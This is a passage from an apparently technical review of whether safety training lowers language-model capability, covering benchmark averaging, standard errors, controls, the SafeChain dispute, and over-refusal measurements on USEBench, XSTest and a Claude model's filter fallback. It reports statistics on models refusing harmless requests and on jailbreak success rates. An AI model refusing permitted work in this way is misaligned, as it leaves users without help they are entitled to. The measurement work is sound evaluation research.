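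This is what one would expect if training made models better at working things out and worse at recalling facts, and an average over both would show mostly the improvement. But the test groups are weak measures of what their labels describe. The culture group contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. The knowledge group includes two general-knowledge sections of MMLU, but also an object-counting task and reading-comprehension questions about stories. Large losses on two tasks are a reason to test cultural knowledge properly, but they are not yet good evidence that alignment erodes it.

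The models also wrote their answers with some randomness, so even an unchanged model would answer a few questions correctly in one run and incorrectly in another. This seems unlikely to explain all the losses. If random variation alone were the cause, it should also have produced large losses and gains in models that had received only light reasoning training. Those models, including the s1.1 family that Huang and colleagues later used for their safety experiments, showed little loss or gain in any group under the same settings.

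Harmon and colleagues point out that a model can stop answering a question correctly without losing the relevant knowledge. When the options were numbers, some models trained on code reasoning answered with the number instead of the option's letter. Others put their answer inside a piece of Python code. The grader marked these replies wrong. Item flips show which questions a model stopped answering correctly, but finding out why requires reading the replies.

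Harmon and colleagues found less forgetting than earlier research on training in stages had led them to expect, and they reject the idea that such training automatically makes a model forget what it learned before. Their work supports the objection to averages much better than the claim that alignment reduces capability. They also studied later training in general. The chat models they tested had probably received some safety data from their developers, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of that data from the effect of the rest of the training.

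### Abilities that the usual tests leave out

Looking at individual questions doesn't help if nobody asks the right ones. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, tried to cover much more of what people use a model for. They organised 28 existing benchmarks, some of them adapted, into three groups:

- CAN covers what a model can do when someone prompts it well, including knowledge, reasoning and performance in other languages.
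- WILL covers what it does by default, such as how readily it answers, how much it includes and how long its replies are.
- HOW covers how reliably it carries out instructions, such as using the required format, operating software tools and keeping track of a long conversation.

They further trained seven chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on general data mixed with legal or medical data. They report every result as a percentage of the original model's score, so a fall of 10% means a drop from 80 to 72, not to 70.

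After training on legal data, the largest Qwen model's performance in languages other than English fell by 16.4%, equivalent to a score dropping from 80 to about 67. Yet it scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on IFEval, so a developer who checked only these two popular tests would conclude that the model had lost nothing. Thede and colleagues measured the drop partly with school mathematics problems in several languages. GSM8K, which also tests school mathematics but only in English, would not reveal it. Each result is an average of three test runs, so a change this large is hard to dismiss as chance.

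Thede and colleagues also averaged all the measurements together, ignoring the three groups. They report that the groups change in distinct ways and that a flat average obscures the differences. The table illustrates this with some of their published figures, which are average changes for two model families after supervised fine-tuning on the legal data.

| Measure | Group | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
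| Knowledge and basic skills | CAN | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Following instructions | HOW | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Keeping track of a conversation | HOW | −16.6% | −10.2% |
| Covering the relevant information | WILL | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of replies | WILL | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Mean of these five | | −16.9% | −16.4% |

The two means are almost equal, but the models changed in different ways. Gemma lost more than twice as much knowledge and skill as Llama, while Llama became much worse at following instructions. Performance in other languages, which is not in the table, fell by as much as 29.4% for Llama and hardly changed for Gemma. These differences would matter to a company choosing between the models, but the mean doesn't show them.

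The table also shows a weakness of measuring so many things. If any drift from the original model counts as a possible loss, the study needs a further argument about which drifts are bad. Shorter replies, for example, pull both means down, yet many users would welcome them, and conversational judges are known to favour length for its own sake. Thede and colleagues accept that some of the changes are matters of preference rather than damage.

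Another reason the results transfer poorly to safety training is that most of these experiments adapted a model to a profession, which sometimes made the model less safe. Llama refused unsafe requests 7.1% less often after DPO on the legal data, which *CapTrack* counts as a loss. Safety training would presumably move this figure the other way. The type of training also mattered. With matched data and settings, scores fell by 12.7% on average after supervised fine-tuning but by only 2.7% after DPO. Even so, DPO could reduce performance in other languages by around 9% while leaving knowledge largely intact. Preference training for safety might do something similar, but nobody can infer that it does from models trained on law.

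Dashtbani and Dmitrienko provide a more direct example from safety training. They compared their method with an existing defence called Deep Refusal, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After Deep Refusal, the model scored 5 points higher than the original on Winogrande and almost 8 points higher on HellaSwag, but it refused 48 of 100 harmless requests, up from 5. Neither benchmark score reflected these extra refusals, which made the model nearly unusable for some purposes.

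### Confidence and variety

A model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy, can change while its accuracy stays the same. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% probability to each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be correct. Calibration matters to anyone who uses the probabilities to decide which answers need checking.

An accuracy average can miss a tenfold change in something useful, such as how well a model judges its own accuracy. In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, RLHF barely changed the model's average exam score. But on a subset of MMLU, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 after it. GPT-4 is an old model, and the comparison covers its post-training as a whole, so it does not show that refusal training was responsible or that current models have the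 same problem.

The other property is variety, and the usual objective for preference training gives a reason to expect less of it. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin a story in either of two ways, and the reward model scores one of them half a point higher. With β at 0.2, maximising the objective multiplies the odds of the favoured opening by e^2.5, or about 12, so the model would use it 92% of the time. A writer who asks for ten different openings would notice the loss of variety, but a test such as GSM8K would not measure it because each problem needs only one correct answer.

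*CapTrack* offers little evidence on this point. Thede and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning made reply lengths more uniform, which they read as a move toward more uniform output. But replies of similar length can differ completely in content, and fine-tuning on legal text might standardise length for reasons unrelated to alignment.

### What averages are good for

A sensible defence of averages is that an average over several tests is usually less noisy than any one of them, because chance errors partly cancel. If five independent tests each have a standard error of 1.2 points, their average has a standard error of about 0.5. An average can therefore reveal a small decline shared by all the tests that no single test would show convincingly.

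Breaking results down, however, makes false alarms more likely. *CapTrack* has 52 measures. If training changed none of them, a researcher using a 5% significance threshold should still expect two or three to look significant. Testing hundreds of subject areas or thousands of individual questions would produce many more false alarms.

A fixed average also makes it harder to cherry-pick results. For Llama-3.2-3B, a critic of safety training could quote the 3-point loss on MMLU, and a supporter could quote the gains on ARC Challenge and Winogrande. Neither can do this if both have agreed beforehand to use the average of a standard set of tests. A standard set also allows at least rough comparisons between methods from different papers, provided the researchers ran the tests in the same way. These advantages depend on choosing the tests before seeing the results, because a researcher who decides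 afterwards whether to count TruthfulQA can still choose the average that supports their view.

The objection to averages is much weaker when the loss is very large. After Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on 1,000 short refusals, its average fell by 31 points, and no sensible weighting of the benchmarks would make that loss disappear. The objection matters most when the average changes by a point or two in either direction, as it does in most recent results for careful methods. A nearly unchanged average does not show whether the model's capabilities also stayed nearly the same.

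### What to report beside an average

The simplest improvement is to publish the score on each test before and after training, with a separate column for tests that measure what the alignment was meant to improve. For Gemma-2-2B, readers would then see a loss of 1.4 points on four capability tests beside a gain of 9.1 in truthfulness, and could decide how to weigh the two. The largest fall on any test is also worth reporting, because someone who wants a model for arithmetic needs to know about a 10-point fall on GSM8K regardless of how the mean changed.

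Counting lost and gained questions takes little extra work, since testing software can record whether each answer was correct. The counts are much more informative when compared with the same counts for two runs of the unchanged starting model. This comparison would directly measure how many answers switch between right and wrong when nothing has been learned or forgotten, which would replace the doubtful assumption about guessing. The developer should also count replies the grader could not read, and keep them separate from wrong answers.

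Finally, a developer could add a few tests outside the usual set, such as mathematics in languages other than English, follow-up questions in a conversation, and calibration. To still guard against cherry-picking, the developer would have to name these tests before training and publish all the results.

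## Whether a measured drop is real and caused by safety training

A model may score lower after safety training by chance, or because any further training would have lowered its score just as much. Researchers have to use statistics to rule out chance and the right comparison model to rule out other causes.

### The standard error of a score and of an average

The questions on a test are a sample of the many that someone could have asked. The standard error of a score is the typical gap between the measured accuracy and the accuracy the model would have over all such questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for language models. For a test of n questions marked right or wrong, with accuracy a,

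$$\mathrm{SE}(a)=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

A score of 40% on the 30 problems of AIME24 has a standard error of 8.9 points, while a score of 91.6% on MATH500 has a standard error of 1.2 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

For the macro-average of K separate tests, the errors combine as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{macro}}=\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{SE}_k^2}$$

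The standard error of a change between two separately measured scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The table applies these formulas to Huang and colleagues' main results for s1.1-32B, with the standard error of each drop in brackets.

| Measure | Questions | Drop after SafeChain | Drop after DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 10.0 (12.2) | 26.7 (10.9) |
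| GPQA | 198 | 7.1 (5.0) | 23.2 (4.9) |
| MATH500 | 500 | 4.2 (1.9) | 42.8 (2.6) |
| Macro-average | | 7.1 (4.5) | 30.9 (4.1) |
| Pooled average | 728 | 5.2 (2.0) | 36.8 (2.2) |

The DirectRefusal drop in the macro-average is 7.6 standard errors, so an unlucky set of questions cannot explain it. The SafeChain drop is 1.6 standard errors. If the training had no effect, a change at least that large in either direction would occur about 11% of the time. The 95% interval for the SafeChain change runs from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of almost 2.

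Most of this uncertainty comes from AIME24, which has 4% of the questions but contributes 84% of the variance of the SafeChain drop. The pooled average depends much less on AIME24. The model answered 586 of the 728 questions correctly before training, 548 after SafeChain and 318 after DirectRefusal. The pooled SafeChain drop is about 2.7 standard errors, or 2.4 if the calculation treats all 728 questions as one sample. Both figures pass the usual threshold for statistical significance.

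The same answers therefore show a significant drop under one average but not under the other. The SafeChain loss is probably real, but these three tests measure its size poorly.

### Comparing answers question by question

These calculations treat the two sets of scores as if they came from different questions, but the model answered the same questions before and after training. Miller recommends a paired analysis, which takes the difference between the two scores on each question and calculates the standard error of those differences. Hard questions tend to be hard for both versions of a model, and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty.

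With right-or-wrong marks, the paired standard error depends only on item flips. With L and G again standing for the shares of questions lost and gained,

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{L+G-(G-L)^2}{n}}$$

On MATH500, s1.1-32B went from 458 correct answers to 437 after SafeChain training, a net loss of 21. If it lost 21 questions and gained none, the paired standard error would be 0.9 points and the drop would be 4.7 standard errors. If it lost 41 and gained 20, the standard error would be 1.6 points and the drop would be 2.7 standard errors. An unpaired calculation gives a drop of 2.2 standard errors in both cases.

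Huang and colleagues published only totals, so readers cannot do this calculation. But the SafeChain drop in the macro-average would be significant if marks before and after training had a correlation above about 0.34 on each test, which could easily be true of two versions of one model.

Models also answer with some randomness. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models statistically, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. Miller calculates that on a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA, two models must differ by 13.2 points for a researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with one answer per question. With ten answers per question, they must differ by 7.5 points. (His arithmetic seems slightly off,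 because his stated assumptions give 12.9 and 6.8.) The 7-point GPQA drop after SafeChain is about half the smallest difference a researcher could reliably detect with one answer per question.

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces the standard error less when the questions come in related groups. DROP asks several questions about each passage, so a model that misreads one passage may get all of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping with Anthropic models, the standard error on DROP tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. It almost doubled on MGSM, a mathematics test that gives the same problems in several languages. A researcher who ignores the grouping can mistake noise for a significant loss in reading or multilingual mathematics.

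### Variation between training runs, test set-ups and judges

None of these formulas accounts for variation between random seeds in training, so an error bar from a single run leaves it out. Changing the seed moved the average score of the larger Tülu 3 model by up to 2.6 points.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's harmfulness varies with the random seed used in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned small models on ordinary instruction data, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the data, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model complied with between 73% and 82% of the same 440 unsafe requests, depending on the seed. The study did not measure capability, but a capability difference between single runs could also come from the seed.

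The best evidence on reasoning scores comes from Xie and colleagues, who repeated the main *Safety Tax* experiment by training s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of passes. The averages in the table are calculated from both papers' scores.

| | Huang and colleagues, before | Huang and colleagues, after | Xie and colleagues, before | Xie and colleagues, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
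| AIME24 | 40.0 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| GPQA | 58.6 | 35.4 | 60.1 | 35.4 |
| MATH500 | 91.6 | 48.8 | 92.6 | 74.4 |
| Average | 63.4 | 32.5 | 59.8 | 43.3 |

The average fell by 16.5 points in the repeat, about half the original 31-point loss. The GPQA scores after training agree almost exactly, but the MATH500 scores differ by 128 questions out of 500. Both teams used the same testing software and questions, so the difference must come from the training run or from settings such as the limit on answer length. DirectRefusal clearly lowers reasoning scores, but the 4-point standard error greatly understates the uncertainty in the 31-point figure.

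Judges also add error to the measured gain in safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on tests with one-letter or yes-or-no answers. Some of the models then replied to dangerous requests with a single character. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier from Meta, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. A researcher who trusted those labels would count a loss of capability as a loss of safety and misplace the model on a graph of safety against capability.

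### Why an insignificant change does not show a zero tax

A small or imprecise experiment will often find no significant change even when training has reduced capability. Even if the macro-average of the three *Safety Tax* tests had not changed, its standard error of about 4.5 points would have left a loss of 7 points plausible.

A researcher needs an equivalence test to show that a tax is close to zero. The researcher first decides how large a change would matter, say 2 points either way, then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within that margin. If the interval extends outside the margin, the result is inconclusive, even if the measured change is close to zero.

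Some of the evidence for a low alignment tax holds up well by this standard. After Ma and colleagues trained Llama with DPO, its average score across six tests rose by 0.1 points. Based on their published intervals, the change was between a loss of about 1.1 points and a gain of about 1.3, which would pass a 2-point margin but not a 1-point one. The 1.35-point drop after supervised fine-tuning would fail both, because its interval extends to a loss of about 2.5 points.

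The number of questions needed depends on how many answers change between right and wrong after training. If 10% change but true accuracy stays the same, a developer would need about 2,100 questions for an 80% chance of passing the test at a 2-point margin. That is almost three times as many as the three benchmarks in *Safety Tax* have together.

A developer also has to set the margin before seeing the results, or they will be tempted to choose one that the model passes. To detect changes in how models behave, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a procedure that includes this step. The procedure also checks the measurement itself by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. The paper cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so some published changes that look significant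 may not be.

### What to compare the trained model with

Whether a real drop can be attributed to safety training depends on what the researcher holds constant. Most papers compare one model before and after safety training, which measures the combined effect of everything the extra training did. The training teaches refusals, but it also moves the weights, exposes the model to another writer's style, and may replace long reasoning with short replies. This comparison is right for someone who plans to apply that same training to that same model, but it cannot show that the safety content caused the loss.

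A second comparison is between the released model and a helpful-only version, which the developer trains to answer well without training it to refuse. This comparison could show how much harmlessness training lowers scores within a full commercial training process, where other training might offset some of the drop. The two versions must otherwise have the same training, because a helpful-only model that stopped training earlier could score lower for that reason alone. The tester also needs to record refusals separately and run both models without outside filters.

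The Tülu 3 experiment that left out the safety data comes close to this design. But removing the data also made the training set smaller, so the two models differed in the amount of training as well as its content.

A matched control removes that difference by replacing the safety examples instead of deleting them. The drop then splits into two parts:

$$\text{after}-\text{before}=(\text{control}-\text{before})+(\text{after}-\text{control})$$

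Suppose a model scores 60 before safety training, 52 after it, and 54 after the control training instead. Any training of that kind would have lowered the score by 6 points, so the safety content accounts for 2 of the 8 points lost.

A control for DirectRefusal could use 1,000 harmless questions, each with one fixed sentence of thought, such as "I can answer this directly", and a short, correct answer. The length, number of passes and learning rate would match those for DirectRefusal. If a model trained on the control also lost most of its mathematics score, the one-sentence thought would be the cause. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues included a control without safety content in their main experiments.

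Fraser and colleagues ran a control experiment on the reverse problem, in which ordinary fine-tuning makes models less safe. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in two instruction datasets and then trained it on its own answers. The resulting model was far less harmful than one trained on the original answers to the same questions. Most of the loss of safety therefore came from training on unfamiliar text rather than from fine-tuning itself. Safety training could weaken reasoning skills for the same reason.

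### The dispute over SafeChain

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of the same name to make reasoning models safer without this loss. They took requests from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes many disguised harmful requests, and had a 70-billion-parameter model in the DeepSeek R1 family answer them with long chains of thought. They kept 40,000 requests for which Llama Guard judged all five sampled answers safe. For comparison, they made a second dataset, WJ-40K, which pairs the same requests with answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that doesn't write out its reasoning.

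Two smaller R1 models were trained on each dataset. MBPP and LiveCodeBench in the table are coding tests. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | R1-7B before | After WJ-40K | After SafeChain | R1-8B before | After WJ-40K | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 75.7 | 79.5 | 74.1 | 69.7 | 74.1 |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 83.6 | 86.6 | 70.0 | 83.2 |
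| AIME24 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 39.0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 45.1 | 51.2 | 54.9 |
| MBPP | 38.9 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 29.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.3 | 14.5 | 39.6 | 40.4 | 17.4 | 40.5 |
| Average | 53.6 | 52.3 | 58.2 | 48.5 | 42.3 | 54.3 |

Training on SafeChain raised the averages by 4.6 and 5.8 points, but these gains are weak evidence that safety training improves reasoning, and the results are better described as showing no clear loss. About three quarters of R1-8B's gain comes from AIME24, where it solved 13 problems instead of 5, while R1-7B solved two fewer there. R1-7B's large gain on HumanEval also appeared after training on WJ-40K, so SafeChain's chains of thought cannot be the reason for it. The starting model may often have failed to give its code in a usable form, and either dataset could have corrected that. On GSM8K, MATH500 and LiveCodeBench,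 the changes after SafeChain ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 0.3.

Huang and colleagues presented their losses as contradicting this paper. But the two teams did very different things with the SafeChain data.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | R1-7B and R1-8B | s1.1-32B, DeepSeek32B and LIMO32B |
| Examples | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of harmless requests | 55% | None |
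| Passes through the data | 2 | 5 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |

Huang and colleagues used a learning rate five times that of Jiang and colleagues and removed every harmless request. Their main model had also learned to reason from other data, whereas Jiang and colleagues trained models on text from a larger member of the same family. When the model and its training text came from the same family, the two papers' results were close, with DeepSeek32B losing only one point on GPQA. Both results can be correct, and neither paper shows which differences mattered.

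In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) also tested both datasets, but on Qwen3 models, which are outside the R1 family. They averaged scores over eight answers per question, which makes their results steadier than the other teams'. They trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones.

| Model | Reasoning average before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
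|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0 | 40.6 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9 | 64.0 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | 74.3 | 73.9 |

These results support Huang and colleagues' finding that SafeChain lowers reasoning, which it did at all three sizes. But the loss from DirectRefusal depends heavily on the procedure. It was 31 points for s1.1-32B in their study and less than 5 here. DirectRefusal also did less damage than SafeChain at every size, the opposite of what they found. LoRA probably explains part of the difference, since it limits how much training can change a model.

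The safety results make it less likely that the training simply traded reasoning for safety. After Qwen3-4B was trained on SafeChain, its rate of harmful replies rose from 8% to 41% on StrongReject, a set of requests that models should refuse, and the model's reasoning did not improve.

### Rewriting the same safety data

If the wording and format of the data cause the loss, rewriting the data while keeping its message should reduce it. Xie and colleagues tested this with a method they call distribution-grounded refinement. They had s1.1-7B rewrite each chain of thought and answer from a safety dataset in its own words. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it, they used the original text. They then trained the model on this data with the same settings as before.

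Average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.7% after training on the rewritten DirectRefusal data, compared with 18.5% after training on the original data, so rewriting prevented about three quarters of the loss. The safety gain was nearly the same. The share of harmful replies on BeaverTails fell from 55.1% before training to 1.9% with the rewritten data and 1.2% with the original.

However, a model asked to restate DirectRefusal's fixed thought is likely to produce something longer and more varied, so the improvement could come from familiar wording, variety or practice at longer reasoning. Rewriting helped much less with STAR-1, whose examples already contained real reasoning. The average after training rose from 40.7% to 44.1%.

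Two other comparisons keep the safety requests the same and vary the source of the answers. The first is between WJ-40K and SafeChain. In the second, Lee and colleagues had each Qwen3 model write its own refusals to SafeChain's harmful requests, after telling it that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. They removed this instruction before training on the replies that Llama Guard passed. The table also gives the share of safe replies to WildJailbreak prompts, which was between 47% and 50% for all five models before training. The averages come from different tests, so only those in the same row can be compared.

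| Starting model | Reasoning before | After text from an unlike source | After text closer to the model's own | Safe replies, unlike source | Safe replies, closer source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 53.6 | 52.3 | 58.2 | 97% | 61% |
| R1-8B | 48.5 | 42.3 | 54.3 | 97% | 63% |
| s1.1-7B (DirectRefusal) | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0 | 39.9 | 44.0 | 50% | 62% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9 | 60.9 | 64.4 | 56% | 71% |

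In every row, the model kept more of its reasoning ability when the training text was closer to its own. For the R1 models this is poor evidence about format, because SafeChain also left them much less safe than WJ-40K did, which is consistent with a fixed trade-off between safety and reasoning. The Qwen3 rows are harder to explain by such a trade-off, since those models ended up both safer and better at reasoning when they trained on their own refusals.

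Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, offer a reason why training on text from another source can reduce capability so much while improving safety so little. Using 500 harmful prompts, they compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen3-0.6B with those of a copy instructed to be safe. The two differed most in the first ten tokens of the reply and much less after the thirtieth, and they differed sharply on opening words such as "Sure" and "Here". Supervised fine-tuning gives every token of an example equal weight, so most of the training on a long refusal adjusts wording that has little to do with whether the model refuses.

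### How much change safety itself requires

Some change is unavoidable, because a model that complies with harmful requests has to stop. Lee and colleagues separate this part from the rest with an identity for any single prompt:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=-\log\alpha+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}^{+})$$

Here r is the distribution of replies in the training data, all of which pass a safety filter. The starting model is p_ref, and α is the probability that its reply passes the filter. The distribution p_ref⁺ includes only the starting model's replies that pass, in their original proportions.

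The first term is the smallest change that would make a model always reply safely. It is about 0.9 for a harmful prompt that the model already answers safely 40% of the time, and 0.01 for a harmless request that it already answers acceptably 99% of the time. The second term measures how far the training text departs from the safe replies the model would have written anyway. It has no upper limit and can be very large for a long reply in somebody else's style. Rewriting the data reduces the second term but not the first.

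The identity describes how much the replies to the training prompts must change, but does not directly measure mathematics scores. Lee and colleagues note that this distance does not by itself determine later performance. The identity is still consistent with the experiments, in which most of the loss varied with the source of the text.

After training on rewritten DirectRefusal data, s1.1-7B still lost 9 points. Learning to refuse could have caused the loss, as could an imperfect rewrite or five passes at a high learning rate. A lighter training run by the same team suggests the last two. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the rewritten data using QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory, with a fifth of the learning rate. Safe replies on three safety tests rose from 38% to 99%, and average reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above the starting model's 57.8%.

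That result comes from a single run, and the training in its comparison run may have had no effect, because the model trained by QLoRA on the original data scored exactly the same as the untrained model on five of the eight tests. The run on rewritten data still shows that a reasoning model can learn to refuse without a measured loss on these four tests. In a separate experiment, ten DirectRefusal examples raised the share of safe replies to 89%, which suggests that much of the training on all 1,000 examples was unnecessary for safety. Xie and colleagues did not report reasoning scores for the models trained on ten examples.

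## Whether a refused question counts as lost capability

A model can score lower after safety training because it can no longer answer some questions correctly, or because it refuses questions it could answer correctly. A user who needs the answer doesn't get it in either case, but only a loss of knowledge or skill damages the model itself. Whether refusals lower a composite score depends on the scoring rule, so two testers can measure very different score drops from safety training on the same model.

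### How a test can bypass refusals

Suppose safety training has taught a model to refuse questions about computer security. When asked a four-option question on the subject in a chat, the model assigns a 95% probability to opening its reply with an apology, 3% to the letter of the right answer, and 2% to the other three letters combined. Likelihood scoring compares only the probabilities of the four letters, so the answer is marked correct. If the tester has the model write a reply instead, the model will usually refuse and score zero.

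Leaving out the chat template has a similar effect. Ma and colleagues ran their six capability tests as plain text and describe such scores as "largely insensitive to safety training". They base this on earlier research, which found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The model learns to begin with a refusal, but if a reply begins another way, its later predictions are roughly what they were before the training. Plain text has no assistant's turn to begin, so the model rarely refuses.

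A steady score on such tests suggests that the model kept its knowledge and skills, but it is almost no help in predicting how often the model will refuse to use them.

### USEBench

In *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025), Mai, Hong and colleagues rewrote part of MMLU so that refusals would count. They took ten questions from each of its 57 subjects, removed the sample questions, and asked models to discuss each option and then answer in a set format. A Llama model correctly answered a question about what a "nop sled" is, a term from computer security, but with a jailbreak defence in place it called the question potentially harmful and refused to answer.

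These 570 questions measure utility in a benchmark called USEBench. For safety, Mai and colleagues applied six kinds of jailbreak to 520 harmful requests to make about 3,000 prompts. For exaggerated safety, their term for over-refusal, they used 500 requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a mosquito, of which half were harmless and half were controversial. A Qwen model sorted the replies to both sets. A reply that apologised and then partly helped lost marks in both parts, because it counted as compliance in the safety part and as a refusal in the over-refusal part.

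Mai and colleagues combine the three parts in a geometric mean:

$$\text{USEIndex}=\sqrt[3]{U\,(1-H)\,(1-R)}$$

Here U is accuracy on the MMLU questions, H is the share of harmful prompts that succeed, and R is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refuses. A very low value on one part pulls a geometric mean down much further than an ordinary average. For example, fine-tuning Llama 3 on synthetic safety preferences lowered its accuracy only from 66% to 62% but raised its false refusals from 19% to 95%. Calculated from the published results, the index fell from 0.81 to 0.31, while an ordinary average of the three parts would have fallen from 0.82 to 0.55. A developer who looked only at MMLU accuracy would have missed the rise in refusals.

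The index can also rise while over-refusal gets much worse. SafeUnlearn, a method that fine-tunes a model to forget harmful knowledge, had the highest score, 0.65, averaged over two models. The same two models averaged 0.49 without any defence. (The published no-defence score, 0.63, averages seven models.) The index rose because far fewer jailbreaks succeeded and accuracy went up, even though false refusals rose from 9% to 41%. Much of the accuracy gain came from one Mistral model, which went from 18% to 50%. Mai and colleagues found that it had mainly become better at using the required answer format.

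Most of the seven defences change or screen the prompt without changing the model's weights. One adds a sample refusal of a harmful request to every prompt. With this defence, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 31% to 3% and its false refusals rose from 46% to 91%. The researchers read the replies to the harmless-sounding requests and found that the model was refusing the sample request instead of the user's.

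### Over-refusal in newer models

Mai and colleagues tested older models, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, but newer ones show the same gap between capability scores and refusals. XSTest, the best-known test for over-refusal, uses harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" (stop a running program). XSB and the much larger OR-Bench work similarly.

Ma and colleagues tested their own models on XSTest and XSB. They trained one version of each model to choose between complying and refusing, and gave another version a third option, a "safe redirect". The table gives percentages except for MT-Bench, which is out of 10.

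| Model | Version | Safe replies to attacks | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, XSB | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Original | 59.9 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 6.20 |
| | Comply or refuse | 90.4 | 20.4 | 54.4 | 5.86 |
| | With safe redirect | 92.9 | 21.6 | 50.0 | 5.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 46.1 | 7.2 | 15.6 | 6.08 |
| | Comply or refuse | 93.4 | 26.4 | 56.8 | 7.36 |
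| | With safe redirect | 87.6 | 16.8 | 42.6 | 6.96 |

The comply-or-refuse version of Llama refused 24 percentage points more of the harmless XSB requests than the original did, although its plain-text capability average was half a point higher. Qwen's refusal rate on these requests rose 41 points, and a little over half of that rise appeared when the researchers added their system prompt, before any training. Adding harmless conversations to the training mixture reduced over-refusal only marginally, while adding harmful ones increased it steeply.

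These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the test writers chose prompts that models were likely to refuse. If one in a hundred of a user's requests resembled an XSB prompt, the rise for Llama would add about one refusal in every 400 requests.

Commercial developers report far lower rates on their own prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives refusal rates for harmless requests on sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of these requests, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 0.35% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.40%. With the system prompt of Anthropic's chat website, Fable 5 refused 0.49%, and its share of harmless replies to harmful requests rose from 96.9% to 98.5%. A system prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can make a model both safer and more likely to refuse without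 any loss of knowledge.

Anthropic ran Fable 5 with its safety filters on and with fallback to another model enabled. A request that the filters diverted to the other model would presumably count as answered, which may be why the 0.01% figure differs so much from what outside testers reported in the same month.

### The Claude Fable 5 fallback

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two models have the same weights, but Anthropic added extra filters to Fable 5, the public version, and removed some of them for Mythos 5, which it gave to a small group of vetted organisations. The filters check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and for work on building competing models. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Developers using the API get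 a refusal unless they turn on this fallback.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it had tuned the filters conservatively to release the model sooner, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Most questions about biology or chemistry would go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to affect fewer than 5% of sessions.

Benchmarks contain more science than most user sessions do. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in the organization's index, mostly science questions, and on 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. The rate was only 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of office work.

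Evaluators then had to decide whose answers to count. Artificial Analysis counted those from Opus 4.8, so its published score of 64.9 for Fable 5 is for a combination of two models. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, also used the fallback in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) because the API refused so many questions about biology and cybersecurity. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI did the same in September for Claude Fable 5.1, with Claude Opus 5 as an additional fallback. Only scores within the same row of this table are comparable.

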